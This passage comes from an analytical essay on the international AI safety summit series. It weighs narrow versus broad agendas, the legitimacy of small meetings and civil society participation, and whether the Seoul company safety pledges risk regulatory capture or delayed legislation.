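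A forum with this niche can still include a wide range of countries, as Bletchley did. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, nine of the countries there, including China, Indonesia and Ukraine, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI. Dennis and colleagues add that China regards itself as a founding member of only two international forums on AI, the summit series and the UN, and does not accept the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance. The broad mix of states therefore helped distinguish the series from existing clubs of rich countries.

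Some advocates of inclusion deny that frontier AI lacked attention. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended Bletchley's narrow focus by saying that there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". A commentary published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, responded that many well-resourced organisations already worked on frontier and catastrophic risk, often with connections to leading technologists and companies. It also raised the concern that attention at a summit gives power to those who receive it. Many research groups and charities did already work on these risks, but Donelan was speaking of global discussions, where private organisations cannot commit governments to anything. The concern about power is harder to answer, because a forum reserved for frontier AI also gives frontier companies regular access to ministers.

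Other forums have since taken up the same issues. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes two meetings held within about six weeks. G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France, and the UN gathered its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN meeting strengthens Velasco's case because countries now have a universal forum for general questions about AI. But the AI summits are no longer the obvious place for heads of government to meet frontier developers, so the G7 meeting weakens it. The AI summits can still include China in such meetings, which the G7 rarely does.

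### The states and companies whose consent matters most

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Dennis and colleagues conclude that without these two governments the summit series "risks becoming a largely empty exercise". A broader summit could lose them by offering too little on the subjects they care about to justify their leaders' time, or by asking them to sign something they dislike on another subject. If either left, the remaining states' promises would cover fewer of the dangerous systems, and those states would have less reason to make promises.

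Ó hÉigeartaigh expects Washington to accept a narrow agenda more readily than a broad one, and also sees a common interest among the American, Chinese and British governments. Each has far more computer systems to protect than a criminal gang does, so they might begin by cooperating against groups that want to use AI to attack infrastructure or commit fraud.

A mixed agenda gives each government more grounds for refusal. Suppose that a text covers five topics and that a government has a one in ten chance of finding each of them unacceptable. It would accept the whole text only 59 per cent of the time, and could reject it while supporting the part on catastrophic risk. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, many observers in Paris suspected that the American refusal was partly due to the language on diversity and inclusion. British officials said they refused because the statement lacked practical clarity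 on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Powerful states can also move an issue to another forum. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of intellectual property, for which the World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the obvious forum. The countries that generate most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization because it offered better means of enforcement. The United States could similarly move AI safety to another forum if the summits became unattractive to it.

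Scholars who favour small groups disagree about which states are essential. Falkner found proposals for climate clubs with between two and twenty members. Only China, the United States, the EU, Russia and India ranked in the top ten on all three of his measures (emissions, economic output and population). Velasco and colleagues say that deciding which countries count as leaders in AI is not straightforward either, and suggest criteria such as national capabilities, talent and jurisdiction over frontier companies.

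A fair amount of the summits' record supports the case for inclusion. China stayed out of only the Seoul texts, and the United States signed in New Delhi alongside more countries than ever before, so a large number of signatories evidently does not drive either government away. One of the conditions the United States reportedly set in Paris was silence on existential risk, so Washington might also have disliked an agenda limited to the most extreme dangers. Dennis and colleagues expected the new American administration to respond better to a focus on national security than to the language of safety.

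Keeping the essential states in may in turn weaken the text. If two of the 28 governments in the earlier example are indispensable and the other 26 are free to stay out, the rule can be no stricter than the lower of the two essential states' limits. That limit averages 0.33, and about 17 of the other states would accept a rule set there. Such a rule is ten times stricter than one requiring unanimity among all 28, but still well below the 0.53 that the host could get by ignoring the two states it most needs. Each further state that the host treats as indispensable lowers the rule again.

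### Which kind of breadth does the damage

| Argument | More states | More civil society groups | More topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for frontier AI | Small effect, mainly on the host's staff | Small effect, mainly on the host's staff | Direct effect |
| Least willing signatory | Direct effect if each state has a veto | No direct effect, since they have no vote | More clauses to which a state can object |
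| No distinct niche | Little effect; a wide mix of states can be part of the niche | Little effect; Velasco counts their presence as part of the niche | Direct effect |
| Loss of essential states and companies | Only if the newcomers bring demands that these reject | Only if the groups bring demands that these reject | Direct effect if they dislike the topics or find them unimportant |

Most of the case against wider summits is therefore a case against more topics, and almost none of it applies to including civil society groups. In practice, though, it can be hard to add countries or civil society groups without also adding topics. A government with no frontier AI companies has little reason to send its prime minister to a meeting about testing frontier models, so a host that wants a hundred countries is likely to add subjects that interest them, such as access to computing power or help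 with skills. Civil society groups also bring their own concerns, and giving them working groups will probably add subjects to the summit's results.

A government that cares about access and skills might accept stronger language on catastrophic risk in exchange for help with them, a trade that an agenda limited to frontier safety would rule out. The trade works only if some participant cares enough about catastrophic risk to ask for that language. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update of the 2025 memo, proposes a separate track for frontier AI, so that wider engagement does not come at its expense. This would protect time and staff for the subject, but it would leave the United States and China as free to refuse as before.

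## Why a small expert meeting may lack legitimacy

A summit that limits its agenda to frontier AI still depends on people who did not attend. Nobody has to follow its declaration, so other governments, companies and voters will act on it only if they accept that its writers had some right to decide. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the moral sense if it meets standards such as justice and democracy, and in the factual sense if people believe that it uses its authority properly. Voters might accept a closed meeting that treats some of them unfairly, or distrust a fair one that they know only from hostile headlines. Most critics of small AI summits make moral claims, which the available experiments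 cannot settle because they measure beliefs.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf identified two ways the European Union could justify its power. It could let citizens take part in decisions (input legitimacy) or solve their problems (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials are competent, open and accountable in how they make decisions, and whether they listen to outsiders. Lünich and Starke (2026) use all three in a handbook chapter on public attitudes to AI governance.

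The Bletchley summit had more input legitimacy than its short guest list suggests, because the governments there ruled more than half of the world's people, largely thanks to China and India. But some of those governments do not hold free elections, and hardly any voters in the other countries had chosen a government for its views on frontier AI. The Seoul summit had less input legitimacy because far fewer governments signed its declaration.

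A small meeting can make its process more legitimate without inviting more people. The hosts can explain how they chose the guests, publish the agenda early, record disagreements and report later on whether each promise was kept. The British government published its objectives and guest list for the Bletchley summit, but its own officials wrote the summary of the discussions. Hosts can't safely publish everything, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would add to the danger, but they can still publish their conclusions and say why they are withholding the rest.

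The case for the legitimacy of a summit on catastrophic risk rests mainly on its results, since it may help prevent a disaster. But if no disaster happens, the public cannot tell whether the summit helped or the danger was never that great. Outsiders have to look at interim results, such as agreed tests for dangerous models or companies' safety plans, which few people can assess for themselves. Most have to trust the assessors, so they have good reason to ask who chose them.

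### The open letter of October 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The main signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and Mozilla (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

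The signatories complained that the government had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI and involved civil society only selectively. They described Bletchley as a closed-door event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They pointed to harms already happening, such as algorithms that dismiss workers, lenders who judge people by their postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed.

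The signatories had a point about trade unions, since none was on the guest list. Their complaint about civil society in general is less clear-cut, because the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, signed the letter although it had a place at the summit.

The letter's signatories wanted to attend in order to discuss dismissals, lending and policing, so meeting their demand would have added topics as well as people. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future dangers, though they did not explain how. One possibility is that regulators would gain legal powers, staff and experience from inspecting hiring software, and could then use them on a frontier developer. That would help with routine oversight, but much less with testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons, which requires rare expertise and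 access to secret information.

Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) contained a similar demand, that the summit's commitments should avoid "alarmist narratives" and bring the world closer to regulation centred on human rights. Amnesty was partly criticising governments, which in its view often use AI to cut costs in ways that make punitive policies harsher for marginalised people. That problem is awkward to raise at a summit where officials set the agenda, and Amnesty had reason to doubt that the hosts would raise it unprompted.

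These statements mix three claims: that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, that a narrow group will define safety to suit its own concerns, and that states will not carry out decisions they did not help to shape. Each could be true while the others are false.

### A say for those who bear the risk

Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision seriously affects should have some influence over it. AI developers and their governments decide which risks to run, and if they misjudge a catastrophic one, people in countries with no AI industry could die. On this view, those people have a claim to take part in the decision.

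The argument for broad participation is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most of the harms in the open letter. A biased lending system in Leeds mainly affects people in Britain, and British law can deal with it, whereas an engineered pandemic would affect everybody. People who want a summit to discuss only worldwide catastrophe therefore have the least justification for excluding most of the world.

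How much say people can claim in a meeting depends on what it decides. A summit that could license or ban models would have great power over outsiders. The Bletchley summit imposed no new rules on countries that missed it, but these meetings do influence which dangers governments study and which promises companies make. That is real power, though not enough to show that every affected group needs a seat. A government could represent its citizens' interests if it consulted them.

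The principle also does not settle what people would want. Some of those at risk might want much stricter limits on frontier AI than the developers' governments do. Others might accept more risk in return for better medicine or faster economic growth, particularly in countries with few doctors. A small group of safety experts cannot determine the acceptable level of risk from technical knowledge alone, because it depends on how people value the benefits.

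### Whose idea of safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked how AI safety should be defined. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks as part of the wider social and technical systems around it.

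Suppose a model can give good advice on growing a dangerous microbe. A purely technical researcher would ask whether training can make the model refuse. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether suppliers check who buys the materials, whether managers press staff to skip safety tests, and whether a hospital would recognise the first cases. All of these questions concern catastrophic risk, but machine learning experts cannot answer most of them. Lazar and Nelson's argument, unlike the open letter's, therefore supports inviting more kinds of expert even to a summit on a single subject.

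Others want the word "safety" to cover more. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this broad definition tied policy to the idea of safe AI. Chen works at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology.

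There is also a philosophical case for a broad definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and should judge each effort on its merits. The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, likewise call for a broader idea of safety that includes AI's social, political and economic impact, and for a more inclusive global dialogue, in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Bengio and another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, signed the call with Nelson. Both men are well known for warning about extreme risks, so support for a broad definition doesn't imply indifference to catastrophe.

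The Elders' list of urgent areas shows what a broad definition might include and omit. It covers peace and security, the rule of law, and the environment. Under peace and security, the signatories mention biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic". The list omits loss of human control over AI, a central concern at Bletchley and Seoul.

Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the broader usage a "purposeful confusion of terms" in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He contrasted existential risk with complaints about how often an image generator depicts women in headscarves. His example is unfair to the signatories of the open letter, who were worried about people losing jobs and loans, but he has a point that using one word for everything is confusing, because officials who report progress on "safety"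 could mean almost anything.

Part of this dispute is only about the word "safety". A host could accept that bias and surveillance are safety problems and still devote one meeting to catastrophe, much as a cardiology conference doesn't imply that eye disease is unimportant. Such a meeting might even be preferable on its merits, given the possible scale of the harm. But governments assign money and staff to work they call "safety", as the British taskforce shows, so the people who define the word help to decide whose problems receive attention. It is therefore reasonable for inclusion advocates to be suspicious of a definition written by a small group, even if the group is sincere.

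The later summits did not adopt the broader safety agenda that had been requested, and by New Delhi the word "safety" had gone from the declaration. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, written for the think tank Brookings, regard this as a loss. They want much more participation, but they also criticise the shift from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions, and they think solidarity and societal impact were never central to the summits. They note that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the organisers put the only all-women panel in a distant room in the last session of the last day. For Geneva, they ask that civil society groups help design the agenda and that participants get help with visas and costs if they need it.

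### Whether excluded states will cooperate

People have less reason to follow rules that others made without them. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that an international body can more easily raise money, make decisions and secure compliance when people regard it as legitimate. Legitimacy should matter more for the AI summits than for most bodies, since the summits have no means of enforcement.

The need for cooperation depends on what the states agree to do. A host can make considerable progress on testing the most capable models with only the few governments that have frontier developers on their territory, and the consent of most other countries makes little immediate difference. That changes if developers publish powerful models for anyone to run or move their data centres abroad. Some measures, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, need wide cooperation from the start, because a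 criminal can order from a country without such checks.

Taking part may make states more willing to cooperate, but it does not ensure that they will, and the summits' record gives the claim only modest support. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and France signed in Seoul but dropped the work on risk thresholds when it hosted a summit.

### What experiments show about participation

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) tests whether the public sees climate talks as more legitimate when civil society takes part. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes three experiments with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

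In one experiment, participants filled five posts in their country's delegation to the next UN climate conference. Most divided the posts fairly evenly between government and civil society. The researchers had reminded some participants about transparency and representation, and others about effective results, but neither reminder changed the choices. Participants may therefore have wanted civil society there for reasons other than those scholars usually give.

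In another experiment, one group saw a delegation made up only of officials, and a second group saw the same delegation with an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association added. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings of how transparent and representative the talks would be, and of whether the delegation could reach a good agreement. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about equally.

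In the last experiment, participants rated a mixed delegation and then learned that their government would remove its civil society members the following year. Their ratings fell sharply on all three measures. A second group rated an officials-only delegation and then learned that civil society would join it, and their ratings rose substantially. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the EU-funded research project confirms the pattern for surveys in India, the United States and China. Including civil society as a fixed condition did not increase legitimacy, but changing existing practice did. Dellmuth and colleagues cite this work for the simpler conclusion that involving civil society increases legitimacy among citizens, but the second experiment does not support that conclusion.

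For the AI summits, this suggests that a host loses little legitimacy by holding a closed meeting if outsiders never expected to attend. It could lose much more by excluding groups that earlier hosts admitted. The British government may therefore have had more freedom to restrict attendance in 2023 than the Swiss government will have in 2027, after the working groups in Paris and open registration in New Delhi. The parallel is loose, however. Gampfer gives no figures for the changes, and workers on a paid-task website don't represent the population of any country. Participants who learn of a change halfway through a survey may also guess that the researchers expect a reaction. Outside the survey, most people would never hear that a summit had cut its guest list.

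Dellmuth and colleagues had a better sample and reported exact effects. In autumn 2016 they surveyed 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, using panels designed to match each country's population. Participants in each treatment group read a short favourable statement about an international body, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, then rated their confidence in that body from 0 to 10. A control group answered without reading anything. The researchers repeated the experiment for security, climate and economic policy.

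| Quality described in the statement | Rise in confidence compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers combined the three policy fields. The largest was about as big as the usual difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. The statements were hypothetical, and people saw each one only once. Dellmuth and colleagues think real, repeated experience would have a larger effect.

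An equal say, the quality closest to what excluded states demand, had the smallest effect, which was not significant in any of the three fields taken separately. Efficiency, the usual argument for small meetings, had nearly twice the effect. The ranking is only suggestive, because the researchers compared each statement with the control group and not with the other statements. In security policy, the field most like work on catastrophic AI risk, only the statements about transparency and democracy within countries had a significant effect. A host who wanted public confidence might therefore gain more from opening the records of a small summit than from enlarging it.

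None of the six statements described civil society groups as present. In *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) surveyed a large number of such groups with different levels of involvement in international bodies. Involvement did not lead them to see these bodies as more democratically legitimate. This counts against the case for inclusion, because the groups that gained access should have been the easiest to persuade. But the survey could not assign involvement at random, and some groups may seek access because they are critical. Groups with access also learn how little their presence changes, which is Hickok and colleagues' complaint about the AI summits.

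Participation might also affect what a meeting achieves, and so its output legitimacy. Vikberg, in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, counted the policies that 15 decision-making bodies in eight international organisations adopted from 1975 to 2017. He found no general relationship between the number of outside participants and the number of policies. The relationship was positive when outsiders could take an active part, for example by addressing the member states, and when their numbers were modest. It was absent or negative when they could only watch or when there were very many of them.

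This fits neither side's case completely. Bletchley looks more like Vikberg's favourable case than New Delhi does, but the bodies he studied adopt policies regularly under fixed rules, whereas each summit has a new host and only one main text. A count of policies also doesn't measure their quality, so fifty weak resolutions would score better than a single strict rule on dangerous models.

Recent surveys on AI ask what kinds of governance people want, not whom a summit should invite. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in several countries, respondents preferred safety to innovation, public to private governance, and international to national governance. These preferences support a summit on frontier risks better than they support the more recent agendas. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), American respondents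 preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, but also thought it very important for the United States to dominate AI.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026), which reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, found that people in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least. A small meeting built around those two powers would therefore bring together the participants each public trusts most and least. Including independent experts may help, since Americans trust them more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI, according to a survey cited in Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*. This favours an expert meeting, provided that the experts are independent of the companies and governments taking part.

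### What safety advocates can reply

Safety advocates can argue that results matter too, and that a small summit that reduces the risk of catastrophe does more for the public than a large one that doesn't. The experiments support the general point, since effective problem-solving raised confidence more than an equal say did. The argument is weaker as a defence of the actual summits, because although Bletchley and Seoul produced a scientific report and company safety plans, nobody can show that these have prevented a disaster. A promise of future results does not excuse a bad process, particularly when keeping better records and publishing how guests are chosen would take so little effort.

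A second reply is that nobody elected the charities and campaign groups, so they cannot claim to speak for the public as a whole. Lünich and Starke's review of the surveys finds that both experts and affected groups often disagree with the general public. *The stakeholder model paradox* reports that as international bodies become more global and more politically contested, the non-state groups around them increasingly defend domestic interests. Better access reduces this tendency somewhat.

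But nobody elected the professors or company heads at Bletchley either, so the reply counts equally against them. It also applies less to some of the open letter's signatories than to others, since trade union members can vote out their leaders, and the TUC's unions have 5.5 million members. Groups without a mandate can still supply information that officials lack or tell the public when a government breaks a promise. Governments often include people from such groups in their delegations to climate talks. By Gampfer's count, 70 per cent of national delegations to the 2011 conference did so. A government could do the same at an AI summit without the host inviting anyone else, and its voters could hold it responsible for the choice.

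The last reply is that a catastrophe would also harm the people left out, so a small group that prevents one is serving them. If the danger is urgent, waiting until everyone has a seat could harm the people the delay was meant to respect. That is a good reason to let a few governments begin early, as those at Bletchley did, but not to keep the others out afterwards, because their exposure to the catastrophe gives them a claim to a say.

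Safety measures can also burden some countries more than others. If the leading states agreed to restrict access to their most capable models, the restriction might protect everyone from misuse, but hospitals and universities in poorer countries could lose the most useful tools. People in those countries could reasonably object to terms they had no part in setting, even if the terms also made them safer. They would have much less to object to if the measure were only a shared set of tests for developers in rich countries.

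## Whether company-heavy summits protect the leading AI developers

The open letter before Bletchley also complained that the companies building advanced AI wanted to shape the rules for it. If they succeed at the public's expense, political scientists call the result regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of American policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry's influence on policymakers brought it about. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades ministers to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad one without industry influence.

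### How a summit could help the companies already ahead

Capture at a summit would start with a gap in knowledge, because developers know what their unreleased models can do and most governments do not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, points out that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. The companies' advice is likely to affect which risks officials think about. A developer that has spent years testing whether its models could help someone make a pathogen will tend to describe AI risk as something such tests can detect. Officials may then hear little about other risks, such as a few firms gaining control of the market.

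The host also needs something to announce. It cannot pass a law at a summit, and the company heads are already there, so a voluntary pledge is the easiest result. Because the host needs the companies' signatures, the companies can offer to do what they already do.

The pledge may then delay legislation, since ministers can point to it whenever someone asks for a bill. All developers would escape regulation, but the leading ones would gain most because a law on frontier AI would apply mainly to them.

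Alternatively, governments may turn the pledge into a law that large firms can easily afford to follow. If writing a safety framework and running the tests it requires cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, may find some rules hard to meet however much they spend, because they cannot easily monitor how people use a model after its release.

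People who fear delay think there is too little regulation and want binding law, while people who fear barriers to smaller firms want lighter rules or exemptions because they think regulation helps incumbents keep out competitors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that generally favours limited regulation, adds that well-meaning campaigners can help incumbents by convincing lawmakers that one problem matters most, after which lobbyists shape the resulting rules in the companies' favour. On this view, safety advocates would be helping the leading AI companies without meaning to.

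A single pledge could do harm by delaying law for some years and then by becoming the model for it, though it can hardly do both at once. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would let them avoid further spending while their competitors had to catch up.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the best test because they are the most specific pledge companies have made at a summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 initial signatories, ranging from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to much smaller developers such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France.

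Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit, explaining how it would test its models, what results would concern it and how it would respond. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below them.

The text leaves much to the companies, and no regulator checks the results. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do more harm than good. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society groups take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

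The companies also had a large part in the drafting. In a UK government press release, the South Korean minister welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two host governments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the pledge drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. These three leading developers were therefore promising roughly what they already did, as the capture theory predicts. But governments looking for the best practice in 2024 would have started with the same three documents, and the pledge asked 13 other companies to do what the three had done.

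Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the total to 20. They were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

### What they published

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the published frameworks. An early, undated version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has 11, and a version from December 2025 has 12. The table combines the two.

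| Status | First signatories (May 2024) | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on the early list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic |
| Framework added by December 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM (summary of its governance practices), Samsung (framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

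Ten of the 16 first signatories had thus published at least a draft. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, applied a stricter standard and found that ten of the 16 had not fully met the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Six first signatories also lacked a full framework, so the F grades probably went to them.

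Six to eight companies broke the promise, depending on whether IBM's and Samsung's documents qualify. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Two other prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

The deadline probably had an effect. Three developers had frameworks before Seoul, and at least 12 had published or announced one by late 2025. More than half of those announcements came in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific report that Bengio leads. Some companies might have written a framework anyway, since European and American lawmakers were taking an interest in the subject.

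### How strong the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and included Siméon Campos, the critic of the Paris summit. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, while Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

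The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only written promises, so a company with careful staff but little in writing would do badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24 per cent.

Their comments on the wording matter more than the exact scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, and often left it unclear who could order one. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards across the industry could fall together. xAI set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft but removed them from the final version. Its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

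The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Unlike other hazardous industries, AI companies rarely use explicit numerical limits on risk, and outsiders have seldom checked whether developers follow their own frameworks.

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or abandoned the central promise, to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. That was the finding of seven outside reviewers who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Some of the four now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic had the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and Mistral and DeepSeek each had an F, according to the institute's summary. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework more than a year after the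 deadline.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Its grades may therefore be harsh. The change in the pause pledges is easier to verify because the companies published both versions.

The four companies could argue that they have kept to the Seoul text, which allows signatories' "approaches" to every paragraph, including the one on halting a model, to evolve with the science if they publish their reasons. But a company that drops a pause because a rival refuses to pause is responding to competition, and the text makes no exception for that. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the companies have complied, so critics can do little except publicize their objections.

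### Delay or barriers to rivals

There is little evidence that the Seoul pledge kept smaller firms out. Mistral, 01.AI and Inflection AI published nothing and paid no fine, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had no obligation. Magic, Cohere and Naver, all far smaller than Google, each produced a framework. Any burden from the pledge fell mostly on the leading developers.

A law based on the leading developers' frameworks might be different. Naver, Cohere and Magic would have the most to add to their own frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues gave them the three lowest scores.

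The facts fit delayed regulation better than barriers to competition. Four of the companies best able to build dangerous models weakened their promises, and no government could stop them. Experts also tend to worry more about weak rules than about barriers. In January and February 2024, before the Seoul summit, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with specialists in government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They excluded employees of general-purpose AI developers. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using regulation to limit competition. One economist said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a single training run cost billions of dollars.

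Interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Some counted companies' own safety policies as agenda-setting. In their view, Anthropic's policy and similar promises gave lawmakers an idea of what regulation should look like and the impression that developers were already being careful. The Seoul pledge did much the same on a larger scale.

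Still, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. The interviews recorded opinions about influence rather than its effects, and they did not measure what happened at any summit.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, sorts the ways companies and governments undermine regulation into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which suggests that this influence leads to too little regulation.

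Birhane and colleagues' total cannot show how much capture took place, and they do not claim that it does. They chose 100 news reports, 75 of them from Reuters, and searched them for instances of capture. A chief executive's remark that rules slow innovation can count as an instance even if no minister acted on it.

Britain offers a small example of a voluntary pledge taking the place of law. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Birhane and colleagues note that the British government has since delayed its AI bill, but it may have had other reasons, such as wanting to attract investment.

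### AI Now's doubts about taking part

The AI Now Institute, which signed the open letter, made the argument about delay in January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit. It argued that summits legitimise voluntary regimes and so create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It wrote that company heads attend these summits but ignore other international forums, and that the second day is usually reserved for closed talks between governments and industry. It also thought that the Seoul pledge covered only a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and neglected work, competition and children's safety online.

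It then asked other groups that challenge the industry, "Should we even engage?" It thought campaigns against AI companies worked best at the national level or, in disputes over data centres, in a single town. A group with five staff that spends a month preparing for a summit cannot spend that month campaigning at home.

The institute did not recommend a boycott. It thought even an unpromising summit could start a debate, as Bletchley's focus on future dangers had started one about present dangers. The French summit's theme of public interest AI had also given campaigners something to build on, although news coverage focused mostly on President Macron's promotion of French companies. For the New Delhi summit, the institute and two partners planned a series of public conversations with critics of the industry, so they took part mainly from outside the summit.

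Its argument depends on what would have happened without the pledges, since a pledge does harm only if it leads a parliament or ministry to regulate less, as may have happened in Britain. Safety advocates have reason to share the concern, because the pledge that could end up replacing law is the summits' main one on catastrophic risk.

### Why governments still need the developers

Developers control the models and test results and employ most of the people who understand them. Governments struggle to hire such people because companies pay more, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Without developers, participants in a summit on frontier AI would have to guess what the developers' next models can do. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation unavoidable and desirable, because it gives regulators expertise and a view of the technology.

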